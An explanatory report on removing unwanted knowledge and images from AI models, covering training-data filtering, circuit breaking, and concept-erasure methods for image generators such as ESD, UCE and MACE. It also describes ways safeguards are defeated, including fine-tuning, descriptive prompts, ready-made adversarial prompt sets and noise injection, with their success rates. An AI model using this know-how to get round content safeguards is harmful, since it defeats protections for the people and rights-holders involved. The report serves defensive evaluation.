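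They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the weights) on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which a determined individual could afford to rent. The filtered models still substantially resisted the attacks. In earlier work, safeguards added to finished models consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

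The attack ended at 10,000 steps, so a longer one might succeed. That figure is also a poor guide for faces, because the missing text covered a broad area of science and one man's face is much less to learn. Someone with an open-weight image model and a folder of film stills would probably need far less training to make the model produce Ford's likeness.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with incorrect information and mixed the results into the training data. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the models' scores, which suggests that leaving the knowledge out is safer than replacing it with falsehoods. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess the answers.

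### Unlearning in a finished text model

The method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering was circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It acts on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. The provider collects examples of unwanted text, x_f, and of ordinary text that the model should still handle well, x_r. It then adds a small set of new weights to the model and trains them to minimise

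L = a · max(0, cos(h_new(x_f), h_old(x_f))) + b · ‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖

Here h_old is the original model's activations, h_new is the altered model's, and a and b set the balance between the two goals. The cosine reaches zero when the new activations for unwanted text are at right angles to the old ones, which should scramble the information that later layers use. The distance term penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text.

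Circuit breaking only suppresses the unwanted text's influence, because that text has already shaped the original weights and the new weights just counteract them. On ordinary questions, it performed about as well as filtering. But its effect quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same training made no difference to the filtered models. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore accidentally undo the protection.

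O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying ability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" around it. A little more training on a relevant task can then revive the ability.

The ranking of the two methods reversed when the user supplied the knowledge. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and tested their models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made the models bad at using the summary, even though it contained the answer.

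| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Little knowledge | Little knowledge |
| After training on unrelated text | Still little | Knowledge returns quickly |
| After training on the unwanted text | Substantial resistance, up to 10,000 steps | Much weaker resistance |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model uses it | Model largely fails to use it |
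| Training on the unwanted text, then answer in the prompt | Model uses it | Model uses it |

Using both methods together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood the attack in the last row. That attack requires access to the weights, so a provider can prevent it by keeping its model hosted and controlling fine-tuning. On a hosted model, filtering is most vulnerable to attacks through the prompt.

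That weakness could help a provider with a licence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted service could leave sensitive knowledge out of its model and give trusted users access to it through a separate database. Similarly, a video service could train its model without licensed characters and supply Disney's approved drawings with each permitted request. When the licence ended, the service could delete the drawings without retraining the model. It would still have to stop users from uploading their own pictures of Mickey, and the results would depend on how well the model can draw from a reference.

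### When the model can work it out anyway

Filtering is less effective when a model can derive the unwanted ability from the data left in training. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had removed hacking-related data from the training material while retaining general coding skills.

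Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on an in-house test in which the model must exploit real software flaws. The version that kept the hacking data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version, which left the data out, solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The released version therefore kept roughly five-sixths of the improvement, gaining almost 48 points over K3 instead of about 57.

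Part of the reason may be that the removal started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, and anything K3 had already learned about hacking probably stayed in the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot took the data out of two later stages. One used general text and code that happened to include security material, and the other was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve, and a model that understands code better will tend to be better at finding flaws in it.

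Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance what AI can do in hacking, a more modest goal than eliminating the ability. By its own count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored higher, at 85.7 per cent. The released model still had considerable hacking ability. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's report *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. No other open-weight model had reached that level.

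An actor's face is more like the biology facts than like hacking, because a model is unlikely to work out what Harrison Ford looks like from images of other men. Forbidden scenes are more like hacking, because a model that can draw both Mickey Mouse and drunk people can draw a drunk Mickey without having seen an example.

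## Erasing a concept from a trained image model

A provider that wants to exclude an actor after training can filter the data and retrain the model, at great expense. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, did this for version 2.0 to exclude explicit pictures, using about 150,000 hours of graphics-chip time. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that the retrained model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

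Concept erasure takes much less computation than training a new model. The provider starts from the finished model and either changes some of its weights or steers it as it runs. Most researchers still develop these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and the figures below are for that model unless otherwise stated.

### Training the model away from a name

Gandikota and colleagues proposed one of the earliest methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs the name of the concept and no pictures. It reverses classifier-free guidance, which normally pushes a picture towards its prompt. ESD trains the model to give the following estimate whenever it receives the name:

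target = ε(x,t) − η[ε(x,c,t) − ε(x,t)]

Here x is a partly denoised picture, t is the step number and c is the embedding of the name, say "Harrison Ford". The original model's noise estimate is ε(x,c,t) with the name and ε(x,t) with no prompt. The bracket is therefore the name's contribution, and η sets how strongly to reverse it. Suppose one number in the estimate is 0.5 without the name and 0.7 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.3, so the name now pushes the picture away from Ford by the same amount it used to push towards him.

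Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that learns. The learning copy makes a partly denoised picture from the concept's name, and the frozen copy estimates the picture's noise with and without the name. The program combines the two estimates into a target and adjusts the learning copy to bring its own estimate closer to this target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, with one picture each time.

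Gandikota and colleagues also had to choose which weights to adjust. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw a car even when the prompt doesn't mention one. They recommend ESD-x for an artist's style and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears without being requested. An actor's face falls between these cases. ESD-x might stop the prompt "Harrison Ford" from producing his face while "Han Solo" still does, whereas ESD-u would block his face across more prompts but also alter more of the model's other images.

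In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that even users with the weights could not get around the erasure, and that the weights were therefore safe to distribute. Later attacks have shown that users with the weights can get around it.

### Solving for new weights directly

A few months later, some of the same researchers found a way to skip the training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, presented UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights in a single step. Each cross-attention layer has two matrices, W_k and W_v, that turn a text embedding c into a key W_k c and a value W_v c. UCE replaces each matrix with the W that minimises

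Σ ‖W c_e − v*‖² + Σ ‖W c_p − W_old c_p‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. For each, c_e is the embedding and v* is the output the provider wants instead. To erase a painter, the provider can set v* to the old output for "art". To erase Ford, it could use the old output for "man". The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve, whose outputs should stay as they were under the old matrix, W_old.

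This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line through points, so it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ v* c_eᵀ + Σ W_old c_p c_pᵀ)(Σ c_e c_eᵀ + Σ c_p c_pᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute, however many concepts are on the two lists.

An example with embeddings of only two numbers shows what the edit does and doesn't control. Let W_old be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Let "Harrison Ford" be (1, 0) and "man" be (0, 1), and let the provider preserve another actor at (0.8, 0.6). It asks UCE to send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and to leave (0.8, 0.6) alone. One matrix does both exactly:

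W = [ 0, 1.33 ; 1, −0.33 ]

The semicolon separates the rows. "Harrison Ford" now produces the output for "man", and the other actor's output is unchanged. But "man" itself, which was on neither list, now maps to (1.33, −0.33). That is only 14 degrees away from (1, 0), the original output for "Harrison Ford", so the common word "man" now produces something close to what the edit removed from his name.

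The provider could add "man" to the preserved list. UCE would then have three constraints in only two dimensions, so it could not satisfy them all exactly. "Man" would map to (0.24, 0.76), which is much better, but "Harrison Ford" would map to (0.32, 0.68) and keep about a third of its old output. The preserved actor would move from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 1.0).

Real models are less fragile. Each embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, and UCE adds a preservation term along each of those directions. These terms guarantee that the formula has a solution and discourage large changes in how the model handles unlisted inputs. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which repeats a UCE-style edit to obtain a matrix made mostly of zeros, keeps a term with the same two purposes. Even so, the objective directly controls only the listed inputs, and the effect on any other phrase depends on how its embedding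 relates to theirs.

### Erasing a hundred people

An erased concept survives partly because the text encoder mixes the words of a prompt together. In "Harrison Ford on a beach", the embedding of "beach" carries some information about Ford. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model still generated a puppy after the embedding of "puppy" was replaced with that of the marker that ends the prompt.

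MACE first changes how the model processes the words around the concept being erased. It uses a closed-form edit like UCE's to make "on a beach" produce the same keys and values after "Harrison Ford" as after "a man". It does not edit the name itself at this stage.

It then trains a small module for each name. The original model generates eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program marks where the person appears. Over 50 updates, the module learns to weaken the attention between those regions and the name. The modules use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A change to a matrix of 768 by 320 numbers would normally require 245,760 values, but at the lowest rank it requires only 1,088.

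Erasing Bill Clinton from a model can also damage its images of Bill Murray, because the two share a first name. Lu and colleagues point out that the early steps of generation produce a vague outline that could become almost anyone, and the identity emerges later. They therefore train the modules mostly on the later, less noisy steps. Erasing Harrison Ford would need the same care to avoid damaging images of Gerald Ford and George Harrison.

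Finally, MACE merges the modules into the model. It solves another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that gives each name the output its own module would have given, because averaging the modules makes them interfere with one another.

Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities and tested the result with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a program that recognises famous faces. It identified the erased people in 4.3 per cent of the pictures made from their names, down from 96.5 per cent. Its recognition rate for 100 other celebrities also fell, from 93.9 per cent to 84.6 per cent. Both main parts of the method mattered. The edit to the surrounding words alone left 67.8 per cent of the erased faces recognisable. Averaging the modules reduced that to almost zero, but the detector then recognised only 32.2 per cent of the people the researchers wanted to keep.

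Even with the full method, the person was still recognisable in about one in 23 pictures when the prompt contained their name. At that rate, a contract promising that an actor would never appear would soon be broken, even if no users were trying to get around the erasure.

### Training against inputs that still work

After UCE has changed the matrix, the provider can strengthen the edit by calculating which input would now produce Ford's old output and erasing that input too. In the two-number example, it is (0.25, 0.75), which the new matrix sends to exactly (1, 0). RECE (Gong and colleagues, 2024) finds such an embedding with a closed-form calculation, erases it with another UCE-style edit and repeats the process a few times. Each round adds constraints on the same matrix, so RECE also has to limit the damage to other concepts.

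AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same year, applies the idea to training by alternating between attack and defence. The attack searches for an adversarial prompt that makes the edited model respond as the original did to the erased name. The defence then trains the model with that prompt in place of the name, with a penalty for changing a set of concepts it should retain. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as suppressing nearby variants as well as the name itself.

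In the AdvUnlearn experiments, erasing a concept within the text encoder resisted adversarial prompts better than erasing it within the denoising network, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025). This makes sense because every prompt passes through the encoder, whereas the denoising network has many layers in which traces of a face can remain. However, searching for adversarial prompts makes training slow.

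STEREO (2025), by Srivatsan and colleagues, first alternates between finding inputs that recover the concept and suppressing them, so each new search must find something different. It then uses the whole collection to erase the concept in a separate final edit. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, see the search as a separate component that could be combined with other erasure methods. They argue that the erasing step causes most of the damage to the model's images of similar people.

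All three methods extend the list of erased inputs automatically, which is an improvement on asking someone to think of synonyms. But the list still contains only inputs that the search can find, and it doesn't cover attacks that start from a picture instead of a prompt.

### What the 2026 designs change

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also edits the text encoder, but without searching for adversarial prompts. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the excluded concept, such as one naming an actor and one describing an unnamed man in the same scene. A discriminator network learns to tell from the embeddings which prompt in each pair contains the concept. The encoder learns to produce embeddings that the discriminator can't tell apart, while a penalty keeps the embeddings of prompts without the concept close to their original values.

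A simple inequality supports this design:

R_concept ≤ R_safe + ½ d

R_concept is the chance that a prompt with the concept produces an excluded picture, R_safe is the same chance for a harmless prompt, and d measures how well the best possible classifier can tell the two sets of embeddings apart. If no classifier can tell them apart, the image network can't either, so the two risks must be equal. The inequality is guaranteed only for the kinds of prompt that the pairs represent.

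Training takes about five seconds. Farashah and colleagues erased one, five and ten celebrities, and in every case the detector recognised them less than 1 per cent of the time. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8 per cent in the original model to 82.6 per cent after ten erasures. The image network doesn't change, though, so anyone with the weights and a copy of the original encoder could undo the erasure by putting that encoder back.

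AEGIS changes the target that the model learns. Li and colleagues erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how far the model's noise estimates moved for related words. The estimate for "naked" moved considerably, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" hardly did. They concluded that a single word can represent a whole concept poorly. AEGIS therefore keeps ESD's formula but replaces the embedding of the concept's name in the target with one optimised to lie nearer the centre of the concept. For an actor, the phrases related to his name might be his nicknames and best-known roles.

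AEGIS also changes how the model balances erasing a concept against keeping the rest intact. Most methods need a set of other concepts for this, but AEGIS just penalises weights for moving away from their original values. Each update has one gradient for erasing and one for keeping, and each gradient is a direction in which to adjust the weights. If they conflict, the program removes the part of the keeping gradient that works against erasure. For instance, if the erasing step is (1, 0) and the keeping step is (−0.5, 1), the program changes the keeping step to (0, 1). Li and colleagues call this gradient regularization projection.

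Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VisualErase* that all methods based on prompts share a weakness. They change what the model draws when given a name, but the model may still be able to draw the face when given something else. VisualErase works from pairs of pictures instead. To erase Taylor Swift, the researchers took 50 pictures of her and used image-editing software to replace her face with an invented one, keeping the pose, clothes and scene.

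The method adds noise to the original picture and trains the model to denoise it into the edited one. If z_t is the noisy original, z_ref is the edited picture, and α_t and σ_t are the amounts of picture and noise at step t, the model learns to estimate

(z_t − α_t z_ref) / σ_t

This is the noise estimate that would lead to the edited picture. Suppose a number in the original picture is 1 and should become 0, with α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and added noise of 0.5. The noisy value is 1.1. Ordinary training would teach the model to estimate the noise as 0.5, which gives back 1, while VisualErase teaches it to estimate 1.83, which gives 0.

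The model learns this target both with the prompt and with no prompt, so the change doesn't depend on the concept's name. The edited pictures also serve as examples of what the model should still draw normally. Training takes 1,000 updates with four pairs each and adjusts 93.5 million weights in the attention layers. In the researchers' tests, the method withstood even a text-free attack that defeated most earlier methods.

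Picture pairs could suit the Disney licence especially well. The provider wants to remove Ford's face but keep Han Solo, which is hard to specify with names. A pair can show exactly what should change, with a photorealistic Ford in costume in one picture and the same scene drawn with a generic face in the other. This would be a new use of the method and would need its own tests.

Every method that redirects a name requires someone to choose where the name should lead. Chatthee and colleagues note that "Barack Obama" could be redirected to "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and they leave the choice to the user of the method. Their training pushes the name's output away from its old value until the similarity between the two falls below a limit. It also requires the output to keep a set share (40 per cent in their experiments) of its original similarity to the replacement. A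 studio may care about the choice of replacement, because it determines who appears when someone types an excluded actor's name.

### Steering the model only as it runs

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene each time the model generates an image. The oldest is the negative prompt, which applies much the same subtraction as ESD, but at every step of generation. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Gandikota and colleagues compared with ESD, is a more elaborate version.

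Newer designs are meant to intervene only where necessary. GLoCE adds a small module for each erased person, with a gate that opens when the unfinished picture starts to resemble that person. Farashah and colleagues found that it preserved other celebrities better than TEA did, but left 5.2 per cent of the erased faces recognisable when it erased five or ten people. It also made generation about 20 per cent slower.

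Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present a method called NLCE that calculates an operator for each concept:

P = I − β P_target + γ P_neighbours P_target

I is the identity matrix, and P_target picks out the part of an embedding that belongs to the erased concept. The operator subtracts that part with strength β, then uses P_neighbours to add back, with strength γ, what similar concepts share with the erased one. When a prompt mentions an erased concept or comes close to one, the program applies the operator to the cross-attention matrices. If the prompt mentions several erased concepts, it multiplies their operators together. The program then finds the regions of the picture where traces of an erased concept remain, weakens the attention there and sets the remaining features to zero.

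*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) acts earlier, on the prompt itself. It builds a network of related words around the erased concept, so that erasing "bear" also covers "grizzly". It then drops from the prompt the words most closely connected to that concept and encodes the shortened prompt again. This is close to a prompt filter that rewrites requests.

Run-time steering is convenient for a hosted model because the provider can turn it on for one request and off for the next. A run-time module could therefore enforce Sora's revocable consent, which a permanent change to shared weights can't. But like a filter, it offers no protection once someone else holds the weights, which is why Chatthee and colleagues excluded methods with detachable modules from their comparison. NLCE and GrOCE also depend on recognising the concept in the prompt, so a prompt that describes the concept without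 using any related word may not trigger them.

### Ten names or thousands

Computing time is rarely the obstacle to erasing more names.

| Method | What it changes | Work involved | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention or the other layers | 1,000 updates for one concept | 100 celebrities, but often with no face in the picture |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | Under a minute | 1,000 artists, with good quality up to 100 |
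| MACE | Key and value matrices | 8 pictures and 50 updates per name, then a merger | 100 celebrities |
| TEA | Text encoder | About 5 seconds | 10 celebrities |
| VisualErase | Attention layers | 50 pairs and 1,000 updates for one celebrity | 1 celebrity |
| GLoCE | Nothing permanent | About 20 per cent more time per picture | 10 celebrities |

The ESD result shows a problem with measuring success by how rarely a detector recognises someone. Lu and colleagues found that after ESD had erased 100 celebrities, prompts containing their names often produced something other than a human face. The detector then finds no celebrity, so the erasure appears to have worked, even though the image may be useless to someone who wanted a permitted picture of a man.

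The main obstacle to longer lists is that erasing many concepts makes the model's other pictures worse. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on 1,000 artists by erasing some of them and preserving all the others. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The original model scored 14.5, and it scored 15.1 with 100 artists erased. With 500 erased, it scored 72.4 and its pictures no longer matched their captions well.

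That result depended on a long list of artists to preserve. Even when UCE erased ten artists, Gandikota and colleagues had to preserve at least 500 others to leave the rest almost unaffected. Lu and colleagues gave UCE only 100 celebrities to preserve, and quality fell outside a reasonable range once it had erased more than ten others. A provider that promises to exclude a few dozen actors may therefore need to name hundreds of people the model should still be able to draw.

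A matrix that takes 768 numbers as input can satisfy at most 768 independent requirements exactly, counting both the names to erase and those to preserve. Beyond that, it can satisfy them only approximately, as with three requirements in two dimensions. MACE uses the same kind of matrix when it merges its modules. Its combined score for erasing and preserving fell as the number of names to erase rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this decline could prevent it from handling thousands.

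A method called EMCID can make more than 1,000 changes to a model at once, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). But changing what a model associates with a word may be easier than stopping it from generating a famous face, so this result doesn't show that a provider could reliably keep a model from depicting any member of an actors' union. For a list that long, checking outputs with a face matcher looks more practical, because adding a face to the matcher doesn't alter the generator.

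### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a poor guide to some current image models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, an open-weight family from Black Forest Labs, use a transformer that processes the prompt and the picture together, so they lack the separate cross-attention layers that ESD-x, UCE and MACE edit. They also learn by flow matching. Training mixes a picture x_0 with noise ε along a straight line,

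x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε

and the network estimates the velocity, ε − x_0, which is the direction along that line.

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes the original ESD as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. The idea behind ESD still works if the developer adapts it. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that applies the same subtraction to velocities and adds a term that weakens attention to the erased name. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) departs further from ESD and treats erasure in these models as a reward-maximisation problem.

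The other older methods differ in which models they suit. UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026). MACE relies on the denoising steps of a diffusion model, so it doesn't suit generators that produce a picture token by token.

Text-encoder methods have an advantage here because they don't change the image network. Farashah and colleagues applied TEA to Stable Diffusion 3.5, then used the altered encoders with FLUX.1-dev without further training. The attack success rate for explicit content fell on all three sets of adversarial prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, TEA's images matched harmless captions slightly less well than those from the two comparison methods. The celebrity tests used only the older model, so they don't show how well TEA removes a face from a current one.

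### Adding a name after release

Exclusion lists change because an actor may withdraw consent, or a studio may license a character that the provider had erased. The simplest response is to edit the current model again, and one more edit takes little compute. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), which deals with requests that arrive one after another, used 200 updates per request for ESD. For a newer method, CUIG-GradProj, it used 2,000, or 1,000 for an artistic style.

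Damage from repeated edits can accumulate. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD tended to harm the model more when they erased artists in sequence, with 1,000 updates for each. A later edit can also partly undo an earlier one, because both change the same weights.

With UCE, the provider can avoid this by returning to the original weights and solving for the whole updated list, which still takes less than a minute. With MACE, it can keep the module for each name and merge the modules again. Either way, the provider can restore someone just by leaving that person's name off the new list. But it has to keep the unedited model, which can still draw everyone on the list, and protect it from leaks.

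Run-time methods make it even easier to add concepts to the list of those to be erased. Han and colleagues designed GrOCE for lists that nobody can complete in advance, and it can erase a new concept without retraining. Later additions don't change the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

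## How well erasure holds against determined users

In most tests of concept erasure, someone types the erased name and a detector checks for the erased face. A determined user will try other methods, some of which need only a text box while others need a copy of the weights. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a stated detector finds the excluded content. Nearly all the figures below are again for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and many concern nudity, which these researchers targeted more often than famous faces.

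### Describing the content without naming it

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 company logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long prompts describing each concept without naming it. The researchers generated 30 pictures per prompt and checked them with a different detector for each kind of content, such as the GIPHY detector for celebrities.

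The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector found the concept. The first number in each pair is for prompts that named the concept, and the second is for long descriptions.

| Content | Original model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3 / 76.8 | 10.3 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 26.2 | 1.4 / 29.5 |
| Celebrities | 89.7 / 7.5 | 3.2 / 2.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 2.7 / 2.4 |
| Art styles | 67.8 / 10.9 | 1.7 / 4.5 | 4.7 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 6.9 |
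| Logos | 42.7 / 15.8 | 9.9 / 10.8 | 6.4 / 11.5 | 10.2 / 10.5 |
| Unsafe content | 52.9 / 39.4 | 19.5 / 29.3 | 37.6 / 33.3 | 18.6 / 34.5 |

The problem is clearest with objects. After MACE erased an object, prompts that named it almost never produced it, but prompts that described it still did in nearly 30 per cent of pictures. The figures for logos look better only because the original model was already bad at drawing a logo from a description. MACE reduced the number of logos by three quarters when the prompt named the company, but by only a third when the prompt described the logo. With long descriptions of unsafe content, MACE made little difference to the results.

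Celebrities are the exception, but the low figures for them are weak evidence of how well the erasure worked because, as Wei and colleagues point out, even the unedited model rarely drew the right person from a description. Hoag and colleagues likewise found that indirect prompts produced celebrities less often than other protected content. EMMA also includes a separate test with synonyms and nicknames, but the researchers skipped it for celebrities. That test would probably have included role names such as "Han Solo", the kind of prompt that matters most for a licence like Disney's.

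Repeating a request also raises the chance of success. At MACE's rate of 2.7 per cent for named celebrities, a user who made the same request 30 times would have a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one recognisable picture, if the attempts were independent. In practice, the model probably produces some faces often and others never.

*Unlearn in Context* suggests why users can get past an erasure by describing a concept instead of naming it. Using an unedited model, the researchers added random noise to the embedding of a prompt for a photo of a church. At a moderate noise level, "church" was still among an image classifier's top five guesses for 91 per cent of the pictures. A concept therefore occupies a region of embeddings, and a method that trains on the name alone may change only a small part of it.

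One remedy is to train with the name to be erased in many ordinary phrases, such as "Henry Cavill waving". The model learns to respond to each phrase as it would to the same phrase with a neutral subject, so that the name loses its effect and "waving" keeps its meaning. The researchers tested this by erasing Mario and having a vision-language model score how closely the pictures resembled him. Adding the remedy to an existing method called AP lowered the score for prompts that described Mario without naming him. But it doesn't help every method. In the main Mario test, adding a version of it to UCE raised the resemblance score from 21.8 to 26.6 out of 100.

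### Prompts written by a program

An adversarial prompt doesn't have to make sense to a person, because a program can write it. Some programs, such as P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, need the erased model's weights and tailor their prompts to that model. Others, such as Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, work without access to the erased model. Lists of their prompts have been published, and anyone could paste one of these prompts into a text box.

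*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tested both kinds of prompt on models with nudity erased. Its own method, HiRM, retrains only the first block of the text encoder so that the encoder's final output for the erased concept points in a different direction. A version called HiRM-S points it towards a chosen replacement. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, as judged by the nudity detector NudeNet.

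| Erasure method | Ready-made prompts (Ring-A-Bell) | Ready-made prompts (MMA-Diffusion) | Prompts tailored to the model (UnlearnDiffAtk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 68 | 78 |
| ESD | 79 | 57 | 75 |
| UCE | 6 | 12 | 35 |
| MACE | 3 | 2 | 41 |
| HiRM-S | 1 | 3 | 19 |

Attacks on MACE succeeded 2 or 3 per cent of the time without access to the weights and 41 per cent of the time with it. The prompts also differed, so access may not explain the whole gap, but all three sets of prompts worked well on the unedited model, which suggests that access explains most of it. ESD failed against all three sets, including those that require no access to the weights.

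Defenders can train against such prompts. Li and colleagues tested this with AEGIS, which targets the centre of a concept instead of one word for it. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ordinary ESD 76 per cent of the time, but only 26 per cent of the time when ESD used AEGIS's target. In their main comparison, the attack success rate was 8.5 per cent for the full AEGIS method and 73 per cent for ESD.

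Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, obtained similar results with a method called S-GRACE. Like AdvUnlearn, it alternates between attack and defence. It searches for embeddings that still produce the concept using one noisy picture at a time, which makes the search fast, and an extra term keeps these embeddings close in meaning to the erased concept. The success rate for nudity, averaged over ordinary prompts and three kinds of attack, was 48.8 per cent with ESD, 18.0 with STEREO, 16.4 with AdvUnlearn and 8.8 with S-GRACE. Training S-GRACE took 4 minutes, compared with 1,170 for AdvUnlearn.

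Figures from different papers are hard to compare. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn 21 per cent of the time in tests by Yin and colleagues and 65 per cent in tests by Li and colleagues. This is probably because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network, where AdvUnlearn is weaker than in the text encoder. A contract that required "AdvUnlearn or equivalent" would not specify whether the provider had to edit the denoising network or the text encoder.

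A hardened model may also resist only the attacks that its developers anticipated. S-GRACE did well against three attacks, but a fourth, called CCE, succeeded 60 per cent of the time. CCE uses much more computation to learn an embedding that brings the erased concept back. It succeeded only 5.6 per cent of the time against STEREO, which uses CCE in training. Because CCE produces an embedding rather than words, someone who can only type a prompt can't use it directly.

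Results also depend on what the provider wants to erase. For S-GRACE, the average attack success rate was zero for Van Gogh's style and 2 per cent for churches, but 22.5 per cent for violence and 50.7 per cent for illegal activity. The search found embeddings that represented these last two, broader concepts poorly, so training against those embeddings left much of each concept intact. Broad rules in a brand appendix, such as a ban on violent scenes, could have the same problem.

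Erasing narrow combinations of concepts looks more promising. Yin and colleagues erased "Mickey Mouse standing in front of Cinderella Castle" and attacked the result with 50 prompts. The attack success rate fell from 94 per cent to zero, and pictures for unrelated captions matched them almost as well as before. After the researchers chose a better list of things to preserve, the model could still draw Mickey and the castle separately in sample pictures. A studio that prohibited pictures of Mickey with a gun would want something close to this. But the test covered only one combination, and a realistic brand appendix could cover thousands.

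Lee and colleagues found that two partial defences worked better together on the newer FLUX model. Ring-A-Bell's ready-made prompts succeeded 41 per cent of the time against an adapted version of ESD, which changes the image network, and 38 per cent of the time against HiRM, which changes only the text encoder. The rate was 13 per cent with both methods, and 3 per cent with HiRM and EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX.

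None of these three papers tested optimised prompts against an erased face. The experiments on nudity show how much difference access and hardening can make, but a studio can't use them to estimate how often such prompts would recover Harrison Ford's face.

### Unfinished pictures and added noise

Someone who runs a diffusion model on their own computer can alter not only the text prompt but also the unfinished pictures between the initial noise and the result. Kevin Lu and colleagues used this kind of access in two tests of erasure in *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (2025). In the first, the original model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. In the second, extra noise is added to the unfinished pictures, which can push the model off the path it learned during erasure.

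Lee and colleagues ran both tests on HiRM and compared the results with those Kevin Lu's team had reported for other methods. The tests covered ten objects, such as a parachute and a golf ball, and three artists' styles. For the objects, an image classifier judged whether the erased object reappeared. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts the model was still meant to draw.

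| Erasure method | Returned when finishing the original's picture (%) | Returned with added noise (%) | Other concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| HiRM-S | 9.4 | 7.0 | 81.1 |

The second test is better evidence of what an erased model can still draw. In the first test, the unfinished picture from the original model may already contain the outline of a parachute, so the erased model may only need to sharpen it. The second test starts from random noise, so if a parachute appears, the erased model must still be able to draw one. With UCE, one appeared more than a fifth of the time.

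Kevin Lu's team used such tests to examine whether an erasure method destroys the model's ability to produce a concept or only steers the model away from it. UCE and ESD-x seem closer to steering. STEREO seems to come closer to destroying the ability, but it also considerably damaged the model's other pictures.

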